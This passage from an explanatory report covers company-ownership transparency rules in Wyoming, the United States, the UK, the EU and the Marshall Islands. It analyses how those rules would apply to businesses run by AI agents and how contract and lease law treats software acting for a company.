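Registered agents also make Wyoming companies available to people who have never been to the state. Insurance Journal's *How Cybercriminals Are Using Wyoming Shell Companies for Global Hacks* (2023) describes a Wyoming company owned by the head of Cloudzy, an internet business, who told Reuters that he lived in Dubai. He denied knowingly ignoring malicious activity and said he had since dissolved the Wyoming company.

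False addresses affect people with no connection to the companies. Tara Berg, a county assessor in Wyoming, told ICIJ that residents had brought her office stacks of mail for companies that had used their home addresses. In neighbouring Colorado, thousands of residents have reported the same problem, according to Paterson (2026), in *Getting weird mail?*

### Changes to Wyoming's law

Wyoming has made suspicious companies easier to close but not much harder to open. A 2025 law, described in the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Providing false information to registered agents*, lets the secretary of state dissolve a company that gave its registered agent false information. Another 2025 law deals with companies that foreign adversaries own or control. The state had already dissolved three companies at the Sheridan address in 2024, after the FBI named them in connection with a scheme to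 evade sanctions on North Korea. But the state dissolves companies only after the fact, and a fraudster can replace a shell company for about $100.

The Wyoming Legislature's bill *Duties of registered agents-amendments* (2026) would have required registered agents to keep the names and addresses of each company's owners. Agents currently have to keep only contact information. The bill passed the state Senate in February, but a House committee set it aside and it died in March.

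Objections to the bill were partly about money. According to WyoFile's *Lawmakers look to curb fraud enabled by Wyoming's limited business regulations* (2026), business filings brought the state about $59.6 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and the secretary of state estimated that the bill could reduce the number of filings by 35–40%. David Pope, an accountant and registered agent, argued that the lost customers would be honest people who wanted privacy, because the bill would do nothing to catch dishonest ones.

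Pope had a point that the bill was weak, because it required registered agents to keep owners' names but not to check that they were real. It also allowed an owner to be another company and exempted DAOs. Pope preferred software like Nevada's, which looks for patterns among managers and registered agents and might detect one name on hundreds of filings. Lodewyk (2026) reports in *Who is Riley Park?* that Wyoming lawmakers planned to consider new safeguards on 11 December 2026.

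### An AI agent as the customer

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so applying their results to one is an inference, though a fairly direct one, because an AI agent can also send emails. The researchers gave formation agents only a name, an email account and a few plausible sentences. A formation agent that asked for nothing more could not have known whether a human had written those sentences.

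An AI agent could also write to far more formation agents than most people would. If one email in ten leads to an offer without ID, as in the second experiment, and the answers are independent, 22 emails give a 90% chance of at least one such offer. Proper checks by one formation agent therefore offer little protection when the customer can try another with almost no effort.

The experiments do not show how formation agents would respond to a customer who admitted to being software. Their weak response to other warning signs suggests that some would not object. But attitudes may have changed since 2021, and some of the platforms that now sell companies to users of AI agents run their own identity checks.

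The researchers also stopped at offers and never formed a company. They withdrew once they knew which documents a formation agent wanted, partly because signing legal papers in a false name would have been a crime. Some businesses that asked for no documents by email might still have required a passport before filing anything, and all of them would have required payment.

It is even less certain that an AI agent could get a working bank account for its company. The study of banks measured how they replied to emails, not whether they opened accounts. A bank that replies politely to a stranger can still require an identity check before it accepts any money, and an AI agent would then need either a human to pass the check or convincing forgeries.

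## What did the United States stop asking about company owners in 2025 and 2026?

From 1 January 2024, most small American companies had to tell the federal government which human beings owned or controlled them. Court orders interrupted the requirement within a year. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped applying it to companies formed in the United States, and in August 2026 it made that exemption permanent. It also plans to delete the reports those companies already filed.

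A company formed in the United States no longer has to report its owners to a federal register. Banks still ask business customers who owns or controls them, and the IRS still requires a human's name before it issues a tax number.

### What companies had to report

The requirement came from the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill. The states and many formation agents did not ask who owned a company, so the Act required companies themselves to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that combats money laundering.

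The Act covered corporations, LLCs and similar entities created by filing a document with a state, as well as foreign companies registered to do business in one. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) required each of them to identify its beneficial owners and the people who had filed the papers to create or register it.

The report had to name every individual who met either of two tests for a beneficial owner. The first test was holding at least 25% of the company, directly or through other companies. The second was having "substantial control", which included senior officers, anyone who could appoint or dismiss them, and anyone who directed or substantially influenced the company's important decisions. A catch-all clause covered other forms of control.

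Suppose the T-shirt seller in Ohio gives her brother 30% of her LLC and hires a manager to run it. The report would have named the seller and her brother as owners and the manager as someone in control. If the brother had only 20% and no say in the business, the report would not have named him.

Under the Act, an individual who acted as a nominee for another individual did not count as a beneficial owner, and the company had to name the person behind the nominee instead.

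Only companies formed or registered from 2024 onwards had to name their company applicants. A report could name up to two: the person who submitted the formation or registration papers and the person mainly responsible for directing the filing. For many companies, one of the two would have been an employee of a formation agent.

The report gave each individual's name, date of birth and address, plus the number and an image of an identity document such as a passport. Companies had 30 days to report changes to their beneficial owners. Whoever filed the report certified that it was true, and anyone who deliberately lied could face a fine and up to two years in prison. But FinCEN relied on that certification when it accepted reports, so someone willing to lie could still have entered a false name.

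The Act and FinCEN's rule exempted 23 categories of entity, such as banks, insurers and publicly listed companies. According to Orrick (2026), they were exempt largely because they were already regulated or reported similar information to the authorities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later found that their regulators generally collect some information on ownership or control, though the type and amount vary.

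Another exemption covered large operating companies, meaning those with a physical office in the United States, more than 20 full-time employees there and more than $5 million in American sales. An AI-run company might earn far more than $5 million without employing anyone. It would then have had to report, even if a conventional competitor with the same sales did not.

### Who could see the reports

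The ownership reports were never public. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023) set out who could see them and under what conditions. Federal agencies could use them for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. State and local police needed a court's authorisation, and foreign authorities had to go through a federal agency. A bank could look up a customer only with the customer's consent.

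A landlord owed rent by a company, or a cyclist hit by its van, therefore had no right to search the database. The Act could help them only indirectly, if the police investigated the same company.

FinCEN also opened the database to agencies in stages. According to a separate 2026 GAO report on safeguards, officials were still working out in March 2026 how to suspend agencies that broke the rules, because a second phase might give more agencies access. By then American companies had been exempt from reporting for a year, so investigators had little chance to find out how useful a full database would be.

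### From 32 million companies to 20,000

Several businesses and trade groups challenged the Act as unconstitutional. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, federal courts in Texas blocked the reporting requirement nationwide in late 2024 and early 2025, through orders in two cases, *Texas Top Cop Shop* and *Smith*. The Supreme Court suspended the *Texas Top Cop Shop* order on 23 January 2025, but the *Smith* order stayed in force, so companies still didn't have to file. On 18 February the court in *Smith* suspended its order, and FinCEN announced that the requirement was back.

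It lasted less than two weeks, until the Treasury announced on 2 March 2025 that it would not enforce penalties against US citizens or American companies and would narrow the rule to foreign companies. FinCEN carried this out through *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), published on 26 March. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments.

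The interim rule cut the number of companies that had to report from approximately 32 million to 20,000, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. About one company in 1,600 still had to report.

FinCEN announced the final rule on 11 August 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule kept the interim exemptions and added some smaller ones, such as no longer requiring foreign companies to name Americans who helped them register. Bisanz and colleagues explain that a company formed in the United States is exempt whatever its size, structure or ownership.

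FinCEN will also delete most of what it has collected. According to KPMG's *CTA Beneficial Ownership Information (BOI) Reporting* (2026), FinCEN plans to go through the database once and remove American companies and anyone whose identity document suggests they are a US person. It will announce when it has finished. It won't delete information about Americans in reports filed after 10 February 2027, even if a company includes it by mistake.

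The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the deletion as covering information about US persons, but it appears to cover more. Morrison Foerster says it covers whatever companies would not have had to report if the final rule had applied from the start. On that description, if a trader in Lisbon owned a Delaware LLC and had reported it in 2024, her details would be deleted too.

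The Act itself survived challenges in court. In December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit reversed an Alabama ruling against it and held that Congress had the power to pass it. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*.

According to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*, the National Small Business Association had asked the justices to strike down the Act because it feared that a future administration would end the exemption and apply the Act to American companies again. A later Treasury could write a new rule, but it would have to collect the deleted information again.

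### The dispute over the exemption

The Act allows the Treasury secretary to exempt a class of entities if their reports "would not serve the public interest" and would not be "highly useful" to investigators. The secretary made both findings in 2025, and the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security agreed. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Interim Final Rule Limiting BOI Filing Requirements Released by Treasury Department* gives the burden on small businesses as a main reason, along with the president's deregulation policy. When the final rule came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it removed a burden on millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security.

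The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Commends FinCEN Interim Final Rule on Beneficial Ownership* (2025), from the federal office that speaks for small businesses, puts the saving at $6.7 billion a year over ten years. Spread over 32 million companies, that is a little over $200 each per year, less than the $300 annual tax on a Delaware LLC. To file the report, a company with one owner mostly had to type in a few details and upload a picture of a passport. Companies with complicated ownership, arguably the ones the Act was meant for, had more to do.

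Opponents say the Treasury was wrong to exempt American companies. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, notes in *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections* that the government's own 2026 risk assessment justified the narrower rule by citing the heightened danger from foreign criminals. Yet foreign criminals commonly use American companies.

This objection is hard to answer. The exemption depends mainly on where a company was formed, so a foreigner who wants to avoid reporting can form a company in Wyoming for about $100 instead of registering a foreign one there. The experiments with formation agents also suggest that the United States is one of the easier places to form a company without showing identification.

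The FACT Coalition quotes the head of the National District Attorneys Association, who said the exemption had significantly hindered prosecutors trying to tell criminals from legitimate businesses. The coalition also warned that the exemption could hurt the United States in a review by the Financial Action Task Force, which had raised the country's rating in 2024 because of the Act.

GAO concluded in May 2026 that the exemption "may perpetuate" the risks from shell companies, because states differ in what they ask about ownership. It also concluded that the Treasury had taken no steps to fill the gap, and recommended that it identify what it could do while keeping the burden on legitimate businesses low. The Treasury disagreed with the recommendations, according to MLex's *US GAO issues report on gaps caused by Corporate Transparency Act exemptions* (2026).

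FinCEN says in the final rule that banks' own checks continue. It reaffirmed that collecting owners' names when a company opens an account is an important control against money laundering. But the American Bankers Association has said that banks alone cannot carry the burden of identifying the owners of risky companies (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in a federal court in Oregon to cancel both the interim and the final rule. Their main claim, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, is that FinCEN exceeded its authority by exempting nearly every entity that Congress had meant to cover.

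Oregon's justice department says FinCEN has exempted 99.9% of businesses (Nguyen, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*, 2026). The challenge will depend largely on whether the power to exempt "any class" of entities extends that far. Congress wrote a long list of exemptions into the Act, which would have been largely pointless if it had expected the Treasury to exempt every American company. But the Act gives the secretary broad power to decide, and the secretary made the findings it requires.

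The states also argue that deleting the reports would break federal record-keeping rules and deprive investigators of evidence. They have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case continues. Sidley says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already started deleting them. American companies remain exempt unless the court rules for the states.

### What companies still have to tell someone

Companies formed abroad must still report to FinCEN if they have registered to do business in a US state and no exemption applies. They must file within 30 days of registering and name only beneficial owners who are not US persons. A foreign company whose beneficial owners are all US persons must therefore file a report about itself that names no owners. A foreign company with no premises or business address in the United States can give its registered agent's address.

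For American companies, the most important remaining check is the customer due diligence rule, which FinCEN adopted in 2016. It applies to banks and some other financial institutions, such as brokers and mutual funds. When a company opens an account, the institution must identify every individual who owns at least 25% of the company. It must also identify one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing the company, even if no one owns as much as 25%.

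The bank must also verify these people's identities. But it can normally accept the company's word that they are the owners and the person in charge, unless it has reason to doubt the claim. A convincing nominee with a genuine passport could therefore pass these checks.

FinCEN has relaxed this rule too. Banks used to have to identify a company's owners again each time it opened another account. FinCEN lifted that requirement in an order of 13 February 2026, described in DLA Piper's *FinCEN issues exceptive relief from beneficial ownership identification and verification requirements* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster, banks must still check the owners when a company first becomes a customer, when they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, and when their own risk assessment calls for another check.

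On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write this change into the rule. The proposal, *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Covered Financial Institutions*, would also confirm that banks may ask about a beneficial owner's immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it, and would bar banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

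Bank regulators welcomed the proposal. The chairman of the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, said it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026). WilmerHale approves of ending the repeated collection of the same information, which it considers of little value and a nuisance to customers. But it advises banks to be careful with questions about immigration, since Congress, the states or a later administration may ask banks to explain them.

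The relaxed timing could matter for AI-run companies, although none of the three changes deals with software. An owner might open an account while running the business herself, then hand every decision to an AI agent a year later. Under the old rule, the bank would have had to ask again who was in charge if she opened a second account. Now it might have no reason to ask unless something looked wrong.

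State laws add little. New York's LLC Transparency Act has been in effect since 1 January 2026, but Troutman describes it as covering only LLCs formed outside the United States and registered to do business in the state, so it doesn't cover a Delaware LLC with an office in Manhattan. Jean-Newman (2026), in *FinCEN Permanently Ends BOI Reporting for U.S. Companies*, says a handful of states still have ownership requirements of some kind.

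### Applying the two tests to an AI-run company

Both of the Act's tests applied to individuals, which in practice meant human beings, so an AI agent could not have been a beneficial owner, however much control it had. The report also had no question about how a company made its decisions. The useful comparison is therefore between the people the 2024 report would have named and the people whose names anyone collects now.

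The original rule worked as intended when a human owned and directed the company and used an AI agent as a tool. The report would have listed the T-shirt seller as the owner of 100% of her LLC and the person in control of it. She would probably also have been the company applicant, even if an AI agent had submitted the certificate. FinCEN's guidance treated a person who formed a company through an automated website as the applicant, and instructing an AI agent is not very different. Today she reports nothing to FinCEN, but her bank and the IRS still have her name.

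In the second arrangement, the owner of an LLC gives an AI agent $100,000 to invest and stops supervising it. The original report would still have named the owner, because the ownership test did not depend on who made the decisions. She would probably have met the control test too, since she could take back the passwords or replace the manager. An investigator would have learned from the report who owned the company, but not that software was running it.

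A paid nominee makes this harder. An AI agent's instructions might come from someone who stays out of sight while a nominee signs as the LLC's only member and manager. The company would have had to report the hidden person, who controlled it through the nominee and the software. A truthful report would have exposed the arrangement, and a false one naming only the nominee would have given the nominee good reason to fear prison.

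The Act did not count a nominee acting for "another individual" as a beneficial owner. Software is not an individual, so if nobody was instructing the AI agent any more, this exclusion, read literally, would not have covered a nominee manager who carried out the agent's decisions. He would have been a beneficial owner himself, as a senior officer. The authorities could then have questioned him, though he might have known very little. No court or agency seems to have considered the point before the exemption made it irrelevant for American companies.

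In the last arrangement, no human owns or directs the company. Such a company, if it can exist at all, could not have completed the report truthfully, because FinCEN expected every company to have at least one individual with substantial control. It would have had to invent a person, name someone who did not qualify, or fail to file, and each of these would have broken the rule or at least invited questions.

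The company applicant would have been more useful here. Somebody must have set up the company or told an AI agent to do so, and for a company formed since 2024, the report should have named that person. Companies did not have to replace the applicant's name if that person later left, so the record would have kept a link to whoever started the company. Reports for older companies would not have included an applicant, so if an AI agent had acquired a company formed in 2019, the record would not have had this link.

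| Arrangement | What a truthful report would have shown under the 2024 rule | Who holds a name now, if the company was formed in the US |
|---|---|---|
| A human owns and directs the company, using an AI agent as a tool | The human, as owner and controller; probably also as company applicant | The bank and the IRS; nothing at FinCEN |
| A human is named on the papers, an AI agent decides | The human owner, or whoever stood behind a nominee; no sign of the AI agent | The bank and the IRS, possibly only the nominee's name if someone lied; nothing at FinCEN |
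| No human owns or directs the company | No beneficial owner, so no valid report; the company applicant, if formed since 2024 | Nobody, unless someone gave the bank or the IRS a false or outdated name; nothing at FinCEN |

One person can use an AI agent to form dozens of companies quickly. Under the original rule, FinCEN's database could have linked those companies through the same passport or driver's licence. The IRS can still link them through the responsible party named on each tax-number application, but tax records are confidential and other agencies can't search them freely. A bank can link only the companies that are its own customers.

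The strictest remaining obstacle for a company without a human is opening a bank account. A bank has to record one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, so an honest application from such a company would fail. The rule covers only accounts at certain institutions, so a company could avoid the requirement by keeping its money in a cryptocurrency wallet and paying suppliers directly from it.

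## How do other countries establish who controls a company?

The United Kingdom has tightened its checks while the United States has loosened its own. Since 18 November 2025, directors have had to prove their identity before a British company can be formed. At least one director must be a human being. EU countries require companies to report their owners to national registers, but the public lost its general right to read those registers in 2022. The Marshall Islands lets people form DAOs without visiting, and it mainly checks members who hold a large share of the votes.

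### The international standard

Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) deals with company ownership. FATF and its regional partner bodies assess countries against the recommendation, although it is not a treaty.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) tightened its recommendation on company ownership in March 2022. According to its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023), authorities must have access to adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about a company's true owners. A public body should hold this information in a registry, unless the country has another efficient way to access it. FATF recommends using several sources because its evaluations found that countries that did so were better at preventing the misuse of companies than countries that relied on one.

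The 2022 FATF revision also defined "nominator" and "nominee shareholder or director". The nominator is the individual or legal person who instructs the nominee, and a nominee director is by definition never the beneficial owner. Countries can require nominees to disclose their status and identify their nominator, or they can license or ban nominees. These rules are only now being tested, and CFATF's *Revisions to Recommendation 24, Part 4* (2024), from FATF's Caribbean partner, scheduled the first report under them for November 2026.

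These definitions leave out software, as the American Act did. A director who carries out an AI agent's decisions has no nominator to disclose, unless a person is instructing the software.

### Naming a manager when there is no owner to name

*Drilling down to the real owners* (2020), by the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, describes FATF's method for finding a company's beneficial owner. The first step is to look for humans who control the company through ownership. If there are none, the next step is to look for humans who control it by other means. If that also fails, the last step is to identify whoever holds "the position of senior managing official".

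Suppose ten friends each own 10% of a company and none has special powers over it. The first two steps might identify nobody, so the bank would record the chief executive. Tax Justice Network calls this fallback highly problematic. A salaried manager may own nothing and may be following orders from someone the bank has not found. FATF's wording, which appears in Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022), does at least specify that the manager should be recorded as a manager and that this does not change the definition of a beneficial owner.

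The fallback identifies the human who holds the title of manager, even if an AI agent makes the decisions. When the software is the only manager, the fallback identifies nobody, because it applies only to natural persons. FATF expects a bank to refuse the account if it cannot complete its checks.

Most AI-run companies would not reach the fallback, because the first step would identify their owners. The fallback matters more for organisations with scattered ownership, such as a DAO with thousands of members.

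### Who appears on the British register

Companies House, the British company registry, lets anyone search its records. Its *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025) presents this as part of a bargain in which owners get limited liability in exchange for putting the company's details on an open register. A landlord can look up a company's directors and owners before letting a warehouse to it, but could not do the same for a Delaware LLC.

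British companies must name their "people with significant control", who are roughly the same as beneficial owners. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) describes them as people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influence key decisions. If the T-shirt seller from Ohio formed a British company and gave her brother 30%, the company would have to name both of them. If he held exactly 25% and had no other influence, it would not have to name him, although the American rule of 2024 would have covered him.

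Each company used to keep its own register of controllers as well. Since November 2025, companies have sent this information only to Companies House, according to DLA Piper's *Identity verification and other company law aspects of the economic crime* (2025).

An open register is of limited use if people can enter whatever they like, as they could in the UK until recently. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) mentions directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House the power to query and reject suspicious filings, which it has used since March 2024. By May 2026 it had removed 145,000 registered office addresses that it suspected companies of using without consent.

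### How people prove their identity

The same Act made identity checks compulsory. A new company's directors must verify their identity before the company can be formed, and its controllers must do so within 14 days of its formation. Existing directors had to verify theirs by the time their company filed its next confirmation statement, a yearly declaration that its details are up to date. The last of these statements was due on 17 November 2026.

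Most people can verify their identity online for free through GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in service. Companies House accepts a biometric passport from any country, so a trader in Lisbon can become a director of a British company without travelling. She receives a personal code and must give it to Companies House in a statement linking her verified identity to her role. Someone who fronts for fifty companies would have to use the same code for all of them, which should make such people easier to find.

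The alternative is to use an authorised corporate service provider, such as an accountant, solicitor or formation agent. According to Companies House's timetable for the reforms, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, these businesses must be registered in the UK and subject to UK money-laundering supervision. The provider takes full legal responsibility for its checks and may lose its authorisation or face prosecution if the checks are inadequate, according to *Companies House identity verification* by ACCA, an accountants' professional body.

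Some British formation agents can now carry out official identity checks. This carries some risk because British agents were among the least strict in the world in the first shell-company experiment, though they have more to lose now.

An AI agent can still prepare and submit the papers, because the identity checks apply to directors and controllers but not yet to whoever files. From November 2027 at the earliest, anyone who files a document will also have to verify their identity, and outside businesses that file for companies will have to be authorised providers. An AI agent would then presumably have to file under a human's verified identity or through an authorised provider.

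### At least one human director

The *Companies Act 2006* requires every British company to have at least one director who is a natural person, and directors must be at least 16 years old. Other companies can also be directors, but according to the official note to the Act, a company cannot be the sole director of another. Unlike a Delaware LLC, every British company in a chain of owners therefore needs a human director.

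If a UK company loses its only human director, the government can order it to appoint another within one to three months. If it ignores the order, the company and any officer at fault commit a crime, punishable by a fine that grows daily. This works well enough when someone is left to pay. But if an AI agent kept running the business after its only director died, the fine might fall on the company alone, which might have no money. Companies House can also remove companies from the register, which would do more to stop such a business.

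Parliament has also passed a ban on corporate directors, but the government has not fully brought it into force. The current plan would still let a British company serve as a director if all of its own directors are humans who have verified their identities. Companies House has set no date for the ban to take full effect.

None of these rules requires the human director to make the decisions. A student who accepts £500 to become a director, shows a genuine passport and leaves an AI agent to run the company would pass the identity check. He would commit an offence if he helped to conceal the person who really controlled the company, but the check would give Companies House no reason to suspect it. Verification gives Britain a real person to question, fine or disqualify, which is more than Delaware gets.

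*New obligations and liabilities for directors*, by the accountancy firm Menzies, says that a director's acts remain valid even if the director skipped the check. A supplier who sold cotton to the company, for example, can still enforce the contract.

### How many have verified, and what happens to the rest

Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), published on 18 November, says around 90% of live companies have complied. More than 12 million appointments have a verified identity. An appointment is one person's role in one company, so the number of verified people is smaller. The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data.

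*Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) gives a more exact figure of 88.1% on 11 November. A further 11.4% of companies were on what the registrar calls a route towards compliance or enforcement, which can include both late forms and prosecutions.

*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that at the end of June only 55% of directors and 42% of controllers had told Companies House that they had verified their identity. The November percentages count companies and cover the requirements tied to the confirmation statement, while some controllers have a separate deadline. Those percentages may therefore be a weaker guide to compliance among controllers who are not directors, whom an investigator would most want to identify behind a nominee.

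Companies House first sends a letter to anyone who misses the deadline. Spotlight on Corruption obtained figures showing that it sent 983,000 of these letters between November 2025 and May 2026, when the register held about 5.5 million companies. In May, 183,000 controllers were in default. After the letter, Companies House can impose a financial penalty, refer the case to the Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct, or prosecute. It is more likely to prosecute people who have committed three or more offences in five years or used false documents.

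The first convictions the Insolvency Service obtained led to small fines. Its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that a London court fined three directors in September. Modinat Banjo, who had signed her company's accounts while unverified, was fined £80, and Jill White was fined £166. Marc Dillon received the largest fine, £307. He had verified his own identity but had not stopped White, his fellow director, from acting while unverified. All three were also convicted over late confirmation statements.

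Fines of this size might persuade someone who forgot to comply, but a fraudster could treat them as a business expense. Disqualification and prison for more serious offences are better deterrents. Dillon's case is more relevant to AI-run companies because it shows that a director can be punished for failing to monitor who else is acting as a director. However, the law concerns unverified individuals, so it would not apply to a director who let software take over.

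Companies House expects every company to have complied, or to be facing follow-up, by the end of March 2027. It also plans to mark overdue checks on the public register, which would warn a landlord or supplier directly. Spotlight on Corruption points out that limited partnerships, corporate directors and the officers of companies that control other companies still have no firm date for verification. FATF is due to evaluate the UK in 2027.

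### The European Union

A 2015 directive required EU countries to set up central registers of beneficial owners, and a 2018 directive gave everyone access to the information on companies. The Court of Justice struck down that public access on 22 November 2022, in *WM and Sovim v Luxembourg Business Registers*. It held that publishing owners' details seriously interfered with their rights to privacy and data protection, and went further than fighting money laundering strictly required. The court accepted that journalists and campaigners working on financial crime could have a legitimate interest in the information. Luxembourg and the Netherlands were among the countries that promptly closed their registers to the public.

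The EU's 2024 package of anti-money-laundering laws gives people with a legitimate interest access to registers of who controls companies. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to adopt the rules on access, and most of the package's other rules apply from 10 July 2027. Journalists, campaigners and academics can qualify, as can people who are about to do business with a company and want to rule out money laundering. A landlord might therefore be able to check a company before signing a lease with it, but a cyclist already injured by the company's van would have a weaker claim to access.

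The package also changes the senior-manager fallback. A company that cannot identify a beneficial owner will have to say so, explain why, and list its senior managers separately. An AI-run company with scattered ownership would at least have to disclose that it had no known beneficial owner, and it would still need human managers to list.

EU law largely lets each country decide whether directors must be human. Germany requires the managing directors of a GmbH, its usual form of private company, to be human, whereas France allows another company to be president of an SAS, a more flexible form. Under a 2019 directive, founders can form at least one type of company entirely online in each member state, using electronic identification. Officials who suspect a false identity may ask the applicant to appear in person.

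In March 2026 the European Commission proposed EU Inc., an optional company form for the whole EU that founders could register online within 48 hours. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to approve the proposal before anyone could use the new form. The 2024 rules on beneficial owners cover companies of every kind, so faster registration would not by itself remove the human from the process.

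### The Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands has let DAOs register as LLCs under a dedicated law since 2022. The founders can live anywhere. A private company, MIDAO, forms the LLCs and acts as their local registered agent.

Members with at least 25% of the governance rights, which usually come with digital tokens, must generally identify themselves. Smaller holders can remain anonymous, known to the others only by a cryptocurrency wallet address. Even if nobody reaches the threshold, at least one human normally has to pass an identity check on the organisation's behalf.

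An AI agent with a wallet could hold 10% of the tokens without anyone asking whether the holder was human. One person or program might also own several wallets with 10% each, which would go undetected under the threshold unless someone linked the wallets. The human who passed the check might have very little say in what the organisation did.

| Place | Is a human required? | Is identity verified? | Who can see the result? |
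|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, at least one director | Yes, for directors and controllers, with gaps for corporate directors and some partnerships | Anyone |
| European Union | Rules on directors vary by country; companies must report human owners or, failing that, senior managers | Electronic identification for online founders; checks on owners vary by country | Authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest |
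| Marshall Islands (DAO LLCs) | Normally at least one identified human | Yes, for that person and generally for members with 25% or more of the votes | Mainly the registered agent and the authorities |
| Delaware, for comparison | A contact person for the registered agent, but no human owner or manager | Not by the state | The public record need not name owners or managers |

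## When an AI agent runs a business today, who signs, rents and employs?

In the cases reported so far, a human or an ordinary company still signs the contracts, rents the premises and employs the staff. The best-documented case is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. An AI agent called Luna sets its prices and chose its staff, but Andon Labs, the start-up behind the experiment, signed the lease and employs the workers. Other AI agents have reportedly formed companies themselves, though nobody has shown that any of these companies lacks a human behind it.

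### Contracts made by software

If the T-shirt seller's AI agent orders 500 shirts from a wholesaler and the wholesaler's software accepts, the order is a binding contract in most of the United States, even if no human reads either message. This follows from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted in some form. *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version lets two "electronic agents" form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. California's version, which FindLaw reproduces, has the same wording.

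The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing it. A contract normally requires an intention to be bound, and according to UETA's official comment, that intention comes from the way people program and use the machine. UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but courts can infer that agreement from the parties' behavior.

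The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce, provided the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". That person can be a company, so if the seller's LLC uses the AI agent, the LLC owes the wholesaler for the shirts, no matter how little she supervised the order. An AI-run company therefore poses little difficulty for contract law, because the wholesaler can sue it like any other customer.

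UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024. According to the UN Information Service (2024), the law covers contracts made with AI and contracts between machines. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

Under the model law, the two sides can agree on how to decide whose action an automated message counts as. If they haven't, it counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person can't escape responsibility just because the result was unexpected or because software, rather than a human, broke a rule.

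### When the software makes a mistake

If a shop owner's AI agent orders 50,000 shirts from a wholesaler instead of 500, she will want to cancel. Under an optional UNCITRAL article, the wholesaler could not rely on the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. An order for 50,000 shirts from a tiny shop might meet both conditions, but an order for 800 probably wouldn't, because it wouldn't look odd to the wholesaler.

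UETA has a narrower rule that protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's software. A customer who types 11 instead of 1 can cancel the order if the website gave her no chance to correct the error, as long as she reports it promptly and hasn't used the goods. The rule doesn't help a company whose own AI agent ordered too much. The company would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually offers less protection when the other side had no reason to suspect an error.

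*Moffatt v Air Canada*, the 2024 case in which the airline called its chatbot a separate legal entity, was about false information. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

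British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It based the award on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relied on. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, so the case is a weak precedent. Air Canada was also an easy defendant, because it was plainly the operator and could afford C$812. If the tribunal had made the same order against an LLC with an empty bank account, Moffatt would have collected nothing.

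### Renting premises

A lease for more than a year generally has to be in writing and signed by the party it is enforced against. An electronic signature is usually enough. No general rule requires a human to make the tenant's decision, so a company could in principle authorise software to agree the terms and apply the signature.

Commercial landlords ask for more than the law requires. A landlord usually wants proof that the person signing has authority to commit the company, which may mean seeing the operating agreement. The landlord will also want accounts, tax returns or bank statements, as well as a deposit and proof of insurance. Because a new LLC has no financial history, the landlord will often ask its owner or a richer company for a guarantee. An AI agent can find the premises and negotiate the rent, but it can't back a guarantee because it owns no property.

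### Employing people

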